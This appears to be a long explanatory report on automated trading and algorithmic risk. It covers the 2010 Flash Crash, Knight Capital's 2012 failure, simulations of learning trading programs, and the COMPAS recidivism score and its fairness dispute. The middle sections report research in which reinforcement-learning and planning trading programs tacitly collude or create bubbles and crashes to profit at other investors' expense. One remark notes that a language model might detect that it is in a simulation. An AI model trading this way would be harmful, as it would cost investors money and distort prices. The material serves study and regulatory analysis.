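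Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in a 2014 revision of the same work that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it. In the abstract of the final version, they say only that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In the text, they say they draw no causal conclusions from comparing holdings with prices, because each affects the other. Writers who cite the study for different conclusions may be relying on different versions.

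### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao, whom British police arrested in April 2015, traded E-minis from his house near Heathrow Airport. US authorities accused him of spoofing, a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead other traders and then cancels them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply can place large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys from them and withdraws the sell orders. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, reports that Sarao allegedly made $40 million this way and that the government brought two cases against him.

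The US complaint alleged that on 6 May Sarao kept up to about $200 million of such orders in the market for more than two hours, and cancelled them minutes before the price reached its lowest point. The orders could have mattered even if very few led to a trade, because other traders saw them and may have held back from buying.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not test this because their data contain only completed trades. Aldrich and colleagues also had millisecond-level records of the orders. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions and a large sale carried out in a particularly disruptive way, which supports the 2010 report. One of them, Joseph Grundfest, was a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

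The question also mattered for Sarao's sentencing. World Finance's *Did the Hound of Hounslow cause the 2010 flash crash?* explains that a link to the crash could have meant a longer sentence, because American sentencing guidelines take account of the financial harm an offender could reasonably have foreseen. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, which established that he had manipulated the market but not that he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

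It is less certain whether he contributed to it. The same is true of the sell program and the high-frequency traders, because nobody can say with confidence how far prices would have fallen if any one of them had been absent. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) attributes this difficulty to the impossibility of fully reconstructing what happened in the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that there was "no one culprit" in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the official report.

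### What kind of software each party used

The sell program is the best documented. The regulators' description of its 9 per cent rule is enough to classify it as rule-based. It adjusted its pace to the market using a fixed formula that people had written, and it did not compare different ways of selling. The exchange's pause and investors' stop-loss orders were also rule-based. Sarao used a commercial trading package that he had asked programmers to adapt, and the function at issue followed a simple rule that kept the orders a few steps away from the current price by moving them whenever the price moved.

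Much less is known about the sixteen high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues classified them from trading records alone and kept their identities confidential. The traders' behaviour fits a strategy of trading on outdated prices before slower traders can change them. A short list of written rules could carry out that strategy, as could a program that used a fitted formula or a trained model to forecast the next price movement. Trading firms had been estimating such forecasts from data for years. The trading records cannot show which of these the sixteen used, or whether they all used the same kind of software.

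Vecellio calls the sixteen high-frequency accounts "autonomous" and most of the others "automated", and lists only the 6,880 smallest accounts as human. These labels describe how orders reached the exchange. High-frequency programs dealt with the exchange directly, while he assumes that the other large traders made their own decisions and used software to carry them out. He applies the labels to whole categories of account, so some of the 5,808 accounts in his largest automated group probably placed their orders by hand. By "autonomous" he does not mean that a program had learned anything or could choose its own methods.

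The stock-market systems fall between these cases. Market makers' systems stopped at preset limits, so that part was rule-based, but the official report does not explain how each firm's system set its prices before then. After the systems stopped, people often decided what to do next. The common description of the Flash Crash as the work of simple written rules is therefore right about the sale that probably set it off but unproven for the fastest traders.

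### Missing controls

Vecellio looked for what could have kept the market stable rather than for someone to blame. He used STAMP, an accident investigation method by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works, if nothing makes the parts act safely together. The investigator draws the system as a process with controllers and looks for four faults: a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a command too early or too late, or stops one too soon or too late.

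In his model of the E-mini market, the exchange's software completes trades, one controller keeps the list of orders, and another can pause trading. He found two gaps. Traders could send in any mix of buy and sell orders, and no control slowed them down if this destabilised the market. The pause always lasted five seconds, the length CME Group had chosen, whether or not the market was ready to reopen.

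CME Group said that its limits on credit and order size worked as intended on 6 May. They could have done so without stopping the sell program, because such limits catch orders that are too large or traders who cannot pay, and the program sent many small orders for a customer with a $75 billion portfolio. The fixed five-second pause probably did no harm that day because it turned out to be long enough, but nothing in the design ensured this. Vecellio's model covers only the E-mini, so it leaves out individual shares, where the most extreme prices occurred.

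Most of the later safeguards concerned those shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that new procedures for cancelling faulty trades were introduced in September 2010, after a trial of circuit breakers began in June. The circuit breakers at first halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC later replaced them with "limit up-limit down", which started in 2013 and blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. The market could then prevent trades at very bad prices instead of cancelling them afterwards.

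The SEC also banned stub quotes, as CME Group had urged, and ordered a single audit trail of trading in American shares and options to make another crash easier to reconstruct. Its market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. These rules limit the damage that a program selling according to volume alone can do to share prices, whatever kind of software it is, but none of them forbids such a program. They did not cover every market, and Kirilenko and colleagues note a similar sudden movement in US government bonds in October 2014.

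### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 had a much more ordinary cause. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight's servers still had a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

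In July 2012 Knight installed new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code used a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders properly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began that morning, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, so those ran Power Peg too. Knight ended up with unwanted trades in 154 stocks. The SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the market access rule.

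Knight's loss came from an implementation error, made worse by poor monitoring, that would have been an error even on a calm day. Nobody at Knight had wanted Power Peg to run, so an investigator who compared the software with the firm's intentions would find the fault. The same check would find no fault in the 2010 sell program, which sold 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume, as its owner had asked.

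### Instructions and interactions

The sell program fits the description of a specification failure fairly well. Its instruction left out the price, and it used volume as a sign that buyers were available, which stopped being true when traders began passing the same contracts around. The company's earlier, slower sale shows that a better instruction was available. But the company got the hedge it wanted for its shares, and much of the harm fell on others, so whether the instruction left out something that mattered depends on whether the company should also have wanted a stable market. The program also kept selling by the same rule after 2:45 while prices recovered, so the rule was dangerous only when buyers were scarce.

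The stop-loss orders are a clearer example. An investor who owns a share worth $40 and places a stop at $38 hopes to limit the loss to about $2. But the order tells the broker to sell at the best available price once the share reaches $38, and on 6 May that price could be one cent. A market maker who had posted the one-cent bid never expected to buy at that price. Both orders worked as written, but neither described what the person who placed it wanted.

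Other parts of the crash cannot be traced to one such instruction. The volume loop required both a seller who followed volume and a group of traders who resold within seconds. Either a price limit in the sell program or more patient buyers could have broken it. The arbitrageurs who carried the selling into the stock market were doing what normally keeps prices in the two markets consistent. The market makers' automatic stops were sensible precautions for each firm, because a firm that keeps buying on faulty data can lose a lot of money. But when many firms stopped at once, the stock market lost most of its buyers, so rewriting one firm's limit would have changed little.

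## Trading programs that learn: what changes

A programmer could have made the 2010 sell program safer by adding a lowest acceptable price. A program that learns to trade by trial and error has no selling rule to correct in this way. People choose what it can observe, which orders it can place and how to score the results, but the strategy develops as the program trades. Economists have studied such programs mostly in simulated markets, where the main problem they have found is excess profit rather than crashes. Programs that each learn only to raise their own profit can end up earning more than competition should allow, at the expense of other investors.

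### One step of Q-learning

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours those that pay. Q-learning is a simple form of it. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise (a state) and a column for every action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. After each action the program updates one entry:

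Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the new state's row. The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ determines how much future rewards count.

Suppose good news about an asset arrives and a trading program can place a small or a large buy order. Its table gives 100 for the small order and 101 for the large one, so it places the large one. Such an order usually earns about 5. This time other people happen to be buying too, the price jumps and the program loses 60. If the best entry in the next state is 101, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95, the new estimate for the large order is

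0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × (−60 + 0.95 × 101) = 94.5.

The small order now has the higher entry, so the program switches to it, even though the large order did badly only by chance. If other people had happened to be selling and the large order had earned 70, its entry would have risen to 107.5. The program would then have kept placing large orders, and ordinary profits of 5 would have brought the entry down, first to 106.8 and eventually to about 101. The program updates only the entries for actions it takes, so it tends to correct entries that are too high but can leave ones that are too low uncorrected. Programmers reduce this problem by making the program choose at random, often at first and rarely later.

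### Two programs in a simulated market

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning programs into a simulated market. They were still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

In each period of the simulation, a new asset appears, trades once and expires at its true value. Two learning programs are given that value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a group of long-term investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets the price with a formula that it keeps re-estimating from past periods.

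Each program receives the current value, the previous value and the previous price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. With 10 possible values and 31 possible prices, its table has 46,500 entries. It has no access to the other program's orders and cannot send it messages, and its only reward is its own profit. It is goal-directed in a limited sense, because the designers listed the orders it could place but not the ordering patterns it might develop.

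The more the two programs buy on good news, the further the price moves against both of them. Take an asset worth 10 more than usual, and suppose that each unit the programs order raises the price by 1. Without random orders, the possibilities look like this:

| What the programs do | Orders | Rise in price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
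| One holds back, the other takes advantage | 2.5 and 3.75 | 6.25 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each can gain in the short run by ordering more while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep holding back.

### How they come to hold back

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have under competition, which is roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

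The previous price makes this possible. Early in training, while both programs order mostly at random, large orders earn the most and get the highest entries in both tables. Later the programs place large orders against each other, which lowers their profits and the entries for large orders. After moderate price moves, the entries for small orders eventually exceed those for large ones. When both programs place small orders, the price again moves only moderately, so they return to the same state and the entries for small orders rise further. After a big price move, large orders still have the higher entries, so both programs return to them for a while.

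Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The programs appear to punish deviations, although nobody wrote a rule for punishment and neither program has a model of the other. To test the explanation, Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more and the other program earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They also disturbed the price with extra random orders. An extra order of about 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order produced no reaction on average, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced a similar burst of aggressive trading. Finally, they removed the previous price from what the programs could observe, and the extra profit fell to zero, which is good evidence that the programs' coordination depended on the price.

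When there is a lot of random trading, each program can learn little about the other's orders from the price, and it doesn't respond when the other is forced to deviate. Both programs still earn well above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided updating in the worked example. Large orders lose the most when random trading goes the wrong way, so their entries fall too far and the programs seldom try them again. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Dou and colleagues use, it would take two losses of 60, instead of one, to put the large order behind the small one. Both programs profit from the bias because both develop it. Dou and colleagues call price triggers "artificial intelligence" and this bias "artificial stupidity". The bias also replaces price triggers as the source of the high profits when there are few long-term investors, however little random trading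 there is.

Either way, prices reflect the news less accurately and the market absorbs orders less easily. In the market with little noise, each program earned an average of about 54 and the long-term investors lost about 108. Extra profits generally shrank as the number of learning programs rose to nine, so the effect is strongest where a few firms dominate.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the word "collusion" implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny that there was any agreement or intent. They instead call behaviour collusion if the traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run at the others' expense. Brown's objection is stronger for the learning bias than for price triggers, because two programs with the same bad habit have not coordinated in any ordinary sense. But the dispute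 hardly affects whether this is an accident, since other investors lose money in both cases and nobody intended it. If a firm knew about the effect and used the programs to exploit it, that would be closer to misuse.

### How far the result extends

The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. Running continuously at one period per second, the fastest would take more than seven months and the slowest nearly 1,600 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a study of product prices, explains part of the delay. While a rival sets prices at random, it does not punish undercutting, so a program cannot yet learn that undercutting is costly. The study also cites research on German petrol stations suggesting that algorithmic pricing took a couple of years to lead to collusion, about as long as human sellers take.

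Trading firms can train programs in simulations before using them, which removes some of the delay. But in Dou and colleagues' main experiments, the programs learned together in the same market. Rival firms would normally train their programs separately, and programs trained that way might not develop matching strategies.

Programs that learn with a neural network instead of a table can produce the same result. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong used this method, called deep reinforcement learning, to simulate competing market makers. The gap between the market makers' buying and selling prices also settled above the competitive level.

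### Bubbles followed by sudden falls

The main experiment could not have produced a crash like the one in 2010. The market maker always sets a price and takes whatever orders are left over, so buyers cannot disappear. Each asset expires after one period, so the programs cannot pass unwanted holdings back and forth as the high-frequency traders did.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), a follow-up by the same three economists, comes closer. It describes programs with a planning module, which accounts for how an order placed now will affect the market later. The simulated market also includes investors who buy because the price has risen. When those investors trade heavily, the planning programs learn to buy together and create a bubble, then sell together and profit from the investors who followed them. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low.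 *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, explains that simpler Q-learning programs did not behave this way. Goldstein's slides, published by the ECB (2026), describe the end of the bubble as a "crash-like reversal".

This feedback loop is like those of 2010, except that those were a side effect of a sale the fund company wanted for other reasons. Here the programs' profits depend on the loop, so training favours the orders that set it off, even though nobody described manipulation to the programs.

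The experiment does not show how likely this is in practice, because the researchers chose to include investors who chase rising prices. The destabilising strategies appear when those investors have enough influence on the market.

### Traders built on language models

Large language models start with what they learned from text in training rather than with an empty table, and a written prompt sets their goal. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several simulations, including one by Lopez-Lira (2025), in which the models interpret financial news and company reports and form strategies from past prices and volumes.

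Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used language models as the traders in a well-known experiment. When people take part, they can know the asset's true value, yet they tend to drive the price far above it before it collapses. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes the design of the language-model version. In one set of markets, all 20 traders were copies of the same model with the same prompt, each trading to maximise its own profit with no information about who the others were. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also ran markets that mixed several models.

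The models did not reliably produce large bubbles. Henning and colleagues found that the models were more consistent than human traders and varied less in their strategies. Similar behaviour is therefore not enough to cause a crash. Twenty traders who all use the asset's true value will tend to keep the price near that value. The experiment does not test conditions like those in 2010, when few traders could tell within seconds what a share was worth. The six models are also old, and newer ones may trade differently.

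Other designs do produce crashes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, agents that sold into a falling market deepened a crash that had already begun. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* describes booms, busts and crashes in TwinMarket, a simulation with a news system and a social network. Its agents could spread rumours and follow dominant voices, which sometimes led to irrational collective behaviour. The difference from the 20 identical traders suggests that communication matters, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

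Some of these simulations use language models to imitate people, so they provide little evidence about what AI traders would do. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) added models as stand-ins for human investors and reproduced a pattern found in real markets, in which assets close to their all-time high tend to earn lower returns afterwards. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* used year-long simulations to test whether models keep or change their trading style as theories of human investors predict, for example by sticking with a style after losses, and found only a partial match. A crash among models that imitate people imperfectly is also weak evidence about human markets.

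The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes a study that directly compares Q-learning programs and language models as they decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. The Q-learning programs tended to act together, and often all withdrew early because their learning had reinforced that choice. The language models stayed closer to the recommendations of economic theory and did not overreact, but were less predictable as a group. A fund can fail when everyone leaves at once, so the Q-learning programs, which had learned only from rewards, were more dangerous in this setting. The risk of a mass withdrawal also makes this study a closer parallel to the disappearance of buyers in 2010 than the collusion experiments are.

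### Measured use and official warnings

Nobody knows how many real traders use programs like these. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues give two signs of adoption: the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and leading hedge funds increasingly use AI for trading.

Broader figures on AI and algorithms in finance don't isolate trading by programs that learn. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites an industry association's finding that 91 per cent of asset managers use AI in their investment process or plan to. That would include a firm whose analysts use AI to predict returns but place their orders by hand. The paper also cites estimates that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of trading volume in US shares. These estimates are based on studies from 2011 and 2014 and include programs that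 follow written rules.

Official bodies have mostly warned about what could happen. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* lists a 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, among works that emphasise the risk of extreme losses and of trouble spreading through the financial system. Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, reported a July 2025 warning from Thiago Fauvrelle and Martin Rohár, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. They feared that retail investors who rely on AI would follow the same advice and set off liquidity crises, in which too many people try to sell at once. Goldstein, speaking for himself and not for the European Central Bank, called on regulators to reconsider rules based on communication or intent between traders, since learning programs may coordinate without either.

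*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* provides simulated figures rather than the missing measurements. It reports that institutional portfolios became 42 per cent more alike between 2013 and 2024, based on simulated portfolios calibrated to patterns in official filings. Its figure of 0.85 for the similarity of algorithms on the day of the 2010 crash also comes from a simulation. The model is about firms whose AI makes similar predictions, and it explicitly excludes programs that merely carry out orders, such as the sell program of 2010.

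### What carries over from 2010

Trading programs were already faster than people in 2010, and learning does not make them place orders faster. Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI would make financial crises faster and more severe, partly through speed and shared data. The collusion experiments cannot test this prediction because they measure time in trading periods, not seconds.

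Both kinds of program can create risk by using similar strategies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can produce sensible prices from poor individual decisions if the traders' mistakes are independent and cancel out. Learning programs trained on the same data or built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

The larger change is that a program can develop a strategy nobody wrote or asked for. The behaviour is then harder to find by reading the program, but it can still be investigated. Dou and colleagues found the price trigger by changing one order and watching what followed, and an investigator could do the same with a copy of a real trading program. Correcting the behaviour is harder. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory may prevent price triggers but make the learning bias worse. Pauses and price bands would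 still stop an extreme fall, but they wouldn't stop two programs from holding back their trading, because the price never moves far enough to trigger these safeguards.

Goldstein considers simulations of AI traders more reliable than laboratory experiments with people, because a program has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This is a fair point about a Q-learning table, but a language model might detect a simulation from its prompt. The argument also does not establish that the simulated market resembles the real one. A program may follow the same strategy in both and still have different effects, because real buyers can withdraw, real firms can switch their programs off, and a real market may change long before the programs have finished learning.

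## COMPAS: how the score is built and what the dispute over it showed

The simulated trading programs kept adjusting their estimates as they traded, but the COMPAS formula stays fixed while courts use it. Its maker estimated the formula's weights from past cases and sold it as part of a larger software package.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company that now trades as equivant, first developed it in 1998. Staff enter a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, and the software produces scores on up to 41 scales. Most of these describe needs, such as stable housing or help with a drug problem, which a probation officer can use to plan supervision. A few estimate the risk of outcomes such as a new offence or a new violent offence.

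Broward County in Florida uses the risk scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers presentence investigations, which produce reports that judges read before sentencing. Courts in Wisconsin also see the scores in such reports. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) concerns a jail in New Mexico, where the scores are meant to predict misconduct in custody. The announcement of equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) lists software modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole.

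### From five inputs to a score out of ten

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) prints a formula for the violent recidivism score, which concerns new offences against people. With a number added to each weight, it reads

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The last three inputs are smaller scores, each the sum of answers to the questionnaire. Noncompliance covers things like failing on probation. The minus signs mean that older people, and people first arrested at a later age, get lower scores. The guide doesn't give the values of the weights, but it explains that the more strongly an input correlated with new offences in Northpointe's study data, the larger its weight.

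More is public about the pretrial scale. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes it as a regression equation that Northpointe fitted to data on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan. The company used survival analysis, a method that accounts for both whether and how soon an event happens.

A raw score means little alone, so the software ranks it against a norm group, a sample of people assessed earlier. Northpointe sorts the group by raw score and divides it into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. In its mixed norm group of 7,381 people, the fifth decile ended at a raw score of −1.7 on the violence scale and the sixth at −1.5, so someone with a raw score of −1.6 gets a decile score of 6. Decile scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

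A decile is a rank, so a score of 8 means that about seven in ten people in the norm group scored lower. A judge can't tell from it how many people with an 8 go on to commit a violent offence. The rank also depends on the norm group, which each agency chooses. Northpointe warns that if the group consisted of very violent people, a low score would not necessarily mean a low risk.

*Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 study of Broward County by researchers at Florida State University, explains how COMPAS differs from older risk scales, which also added up points. Professionals agreed among themselves how much each factor in the older scales should count, while Northpointe took the weights for COMPAS from data. That makes COMPAS a fitted risk score and, in a thin sense, an example of statistical learning. Nobody wrote a rule that a first arrest at 16 adds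 a certain number of points, and different data would have produced different weights. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) remark that COMPAS isn't an example of modern machine learning, though this is easy to forget because it has been so prominent in debates about the subject.

### 137 questions or six inputs

Accounts of COMPAS have often made it sound more complicated than this. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, published in *Science Advances*, Dressel and Farid (2018) contrasted its 137 features with a two-feature formula that was just as accurate. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern needs and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

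The two sides were counting different things. The full questionnaire supplies 137 variables, while the printed violence formula has five inputs. Three of the five are sums of questionnaire answers, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind them. The other two inputs are ages, which bring the total to 28, the same number of items as in Northpointe's own table for this scale. Northpointe's reply doesn't list its six inputs, so it is unclear why the printed formula has only five. Rudin and colleagues first wrote that COMPAS "is based on 137 variables", then changed this to "up to 137" in the published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

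### The age curve

Age can outweigh a violent record in the violence score, so it matters exactly how the formula treats age. Northpointe's guide describes a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has five prior arrests for violence or weapons. His violence score is only 3, but it would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16.

In the printed formula, each additional year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this on data from Broward County, using defendants with no earlier record, whose current age was also their age at first arrest. The other inputs can only raise the score, so the lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age alone. If the printed formula were right, these scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age, but they lay on a curve.

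On the violence scale, the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted falls by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22 and by 0.025 points a year after 48. Between 25 and 51 it falls by about 1.3 points. That drop is enough to move someone from an 8 to a 3 in Northpointe's mixed norm group, as in the guide's example, even if age at first arrest has no effect.

The test assumes that the data include, at most ages, somebody with the lowest possible value on every other input. Rudin and colleagues could not fully check this because they had no data on education, employment or drug use. But Northpointe's reply supports their conclusion. Two of its researchers called the printed formula an informal description for practitioners and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice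 Risk Scoring*, answered that the "informal description" is an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it literally.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method behind the best-known study of COMPAS, published in 2016. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They used names and dates of birth to find each person's criminal record up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75 per cent.

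To compare COMPAS's errors by race, ProPublica used data on 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share with a medium or high score, among those with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
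| False negative rate (share with a low score, among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (share with a new arrest, among those with a medium or high score) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score. Yet about the same share of black and white defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again.

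The reporters also used a regression to compare defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later arrests, and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues reject this result, saying it assumes a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's regression actually sorts people into three age bands. But the middle band runs from 25 to 45, and Rudin and colleagues' age curve falls a long way between those ages, so their objection is still partly valid. After subtracting the age curve, they concluded that the score does not necessarily depend on race. They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

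ProPublica also found a difference between the sexes, which attracted much less attention. Among people with a high score, about 61 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women reoffended within two years. The score therefore failed predictive parity, the condition that a high-risk label should be right equally often in each group. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

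### Arrests and offences

The studies in this dispute measured arrests rather than reoffending itself. ProPublica counted new arrests, and Northpointe had used arrests with a charge in its own 2009 study. A low score therefore counts as correct when someone commits a burglary and isn't caught, and a high score counts as correct when the police arrest an innocent person.

This can hide a bias even if the score predicts arrests equally well for everyone. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police arrest 90 per cent of the reoffenders in one and 70 per cent in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 45 and 35 per cent, although the true rate is the same. Suppose also that in both places the police later arrest 60 per cent of the people labelled high-risk. If they arrest no innocent people, and catch labelled reoffenders as often as others, then 67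 per cent of the labelled people in the first neighbourhood have reoffended, compared with 86 per cent in the second. Judged by arrests, the label looks equally reliable in both places, but people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood get it at a lower real risk of reoffending.

The Broward data cannot show how large this effect was, because they omit crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Rudin and colleagues agree with the researcher Sarah Desmarais that convictions are a better measure than arrests. Counting convictions would exclude some arrests of innocent people, but it would still miss every crime the police never solved.

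### The replies and a correction

Northpointe rejected all of ProPublica's claims of racial bias. Its reply relied on predictive parity, and by that standard the figures of 63 and 59 per cent look fairly even.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), reanalysed the data without endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They used a standard test of bias from education and psychology, checking whether the same score predicted the same outcome in each group. Among people with low scores, 35 per cent of black and 29 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. The shares were 56 and 53 per cent for medium scores, and 75 and 73 per cent for high ones. Adding race to a model that already included the score did not significantly improve the prediction. On this test, the score did not overstate the risk that black defendants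 would have a new arrest.

They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but when they repeated the analysis both ways, they still found a disparity. With ProPublica's grouping, the false positive rates were 42 per cent for black defendants and 22 per cent for white ones. When only high scores counted as a prediction of reoffending, the rates fell to 14 and 5 per cent, but the ratio between them rose from about two to almost three.

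Flores and colleagues also say that Northpointe designed the two recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and that ProPublica should not have tested them on defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was already using the scales on those defendants. If the scales are unsuitable before trial, they were unsuitable for the county's decisions too, so this objection may be more damaging to the county than to ProPublica.

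A later paper, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its data. The reporters needed two years of records for each person. They dropped people with less than two years of records who had not been rearrested, but kept those who had. This inflated the share who reoffended from about 36 per cent to 45 per cent.

The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, because those concern only people without a new arrest, but it does affect how often a medium or high score was right. If the score caught the same share of reoffenders in the corrected data, that figure falls from 61 to about 52 per cent overall. So the correction doesn't change ProPublica's main finding, and it makes the score look worse on the kind of measure Northpointe prefers. It doesn't by itself show whether the results on that measure are still similar for the two groups.

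### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because, when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be equal on every measure. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published a short formula for this in 2017:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders not labeled high-risk. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. Predictive parity means PPV is the same in each group.

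The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and (1 − FNR) × pN of them have the label. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all the labels, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Multiplying the number of correct labels by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

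Take two groups of 3,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In both groups, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 975 | 780 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 650 | 520 |
| All non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet the false positive rates are 14 points apart. Lowering the first group's rate to the other's 29 per cent without changing PPV would mean missing 57 per cent of the first group's reoffenders, compared with 35 per cent in the other. Equalising both error rates would instead make the label right less often in the group with the lower base rate.

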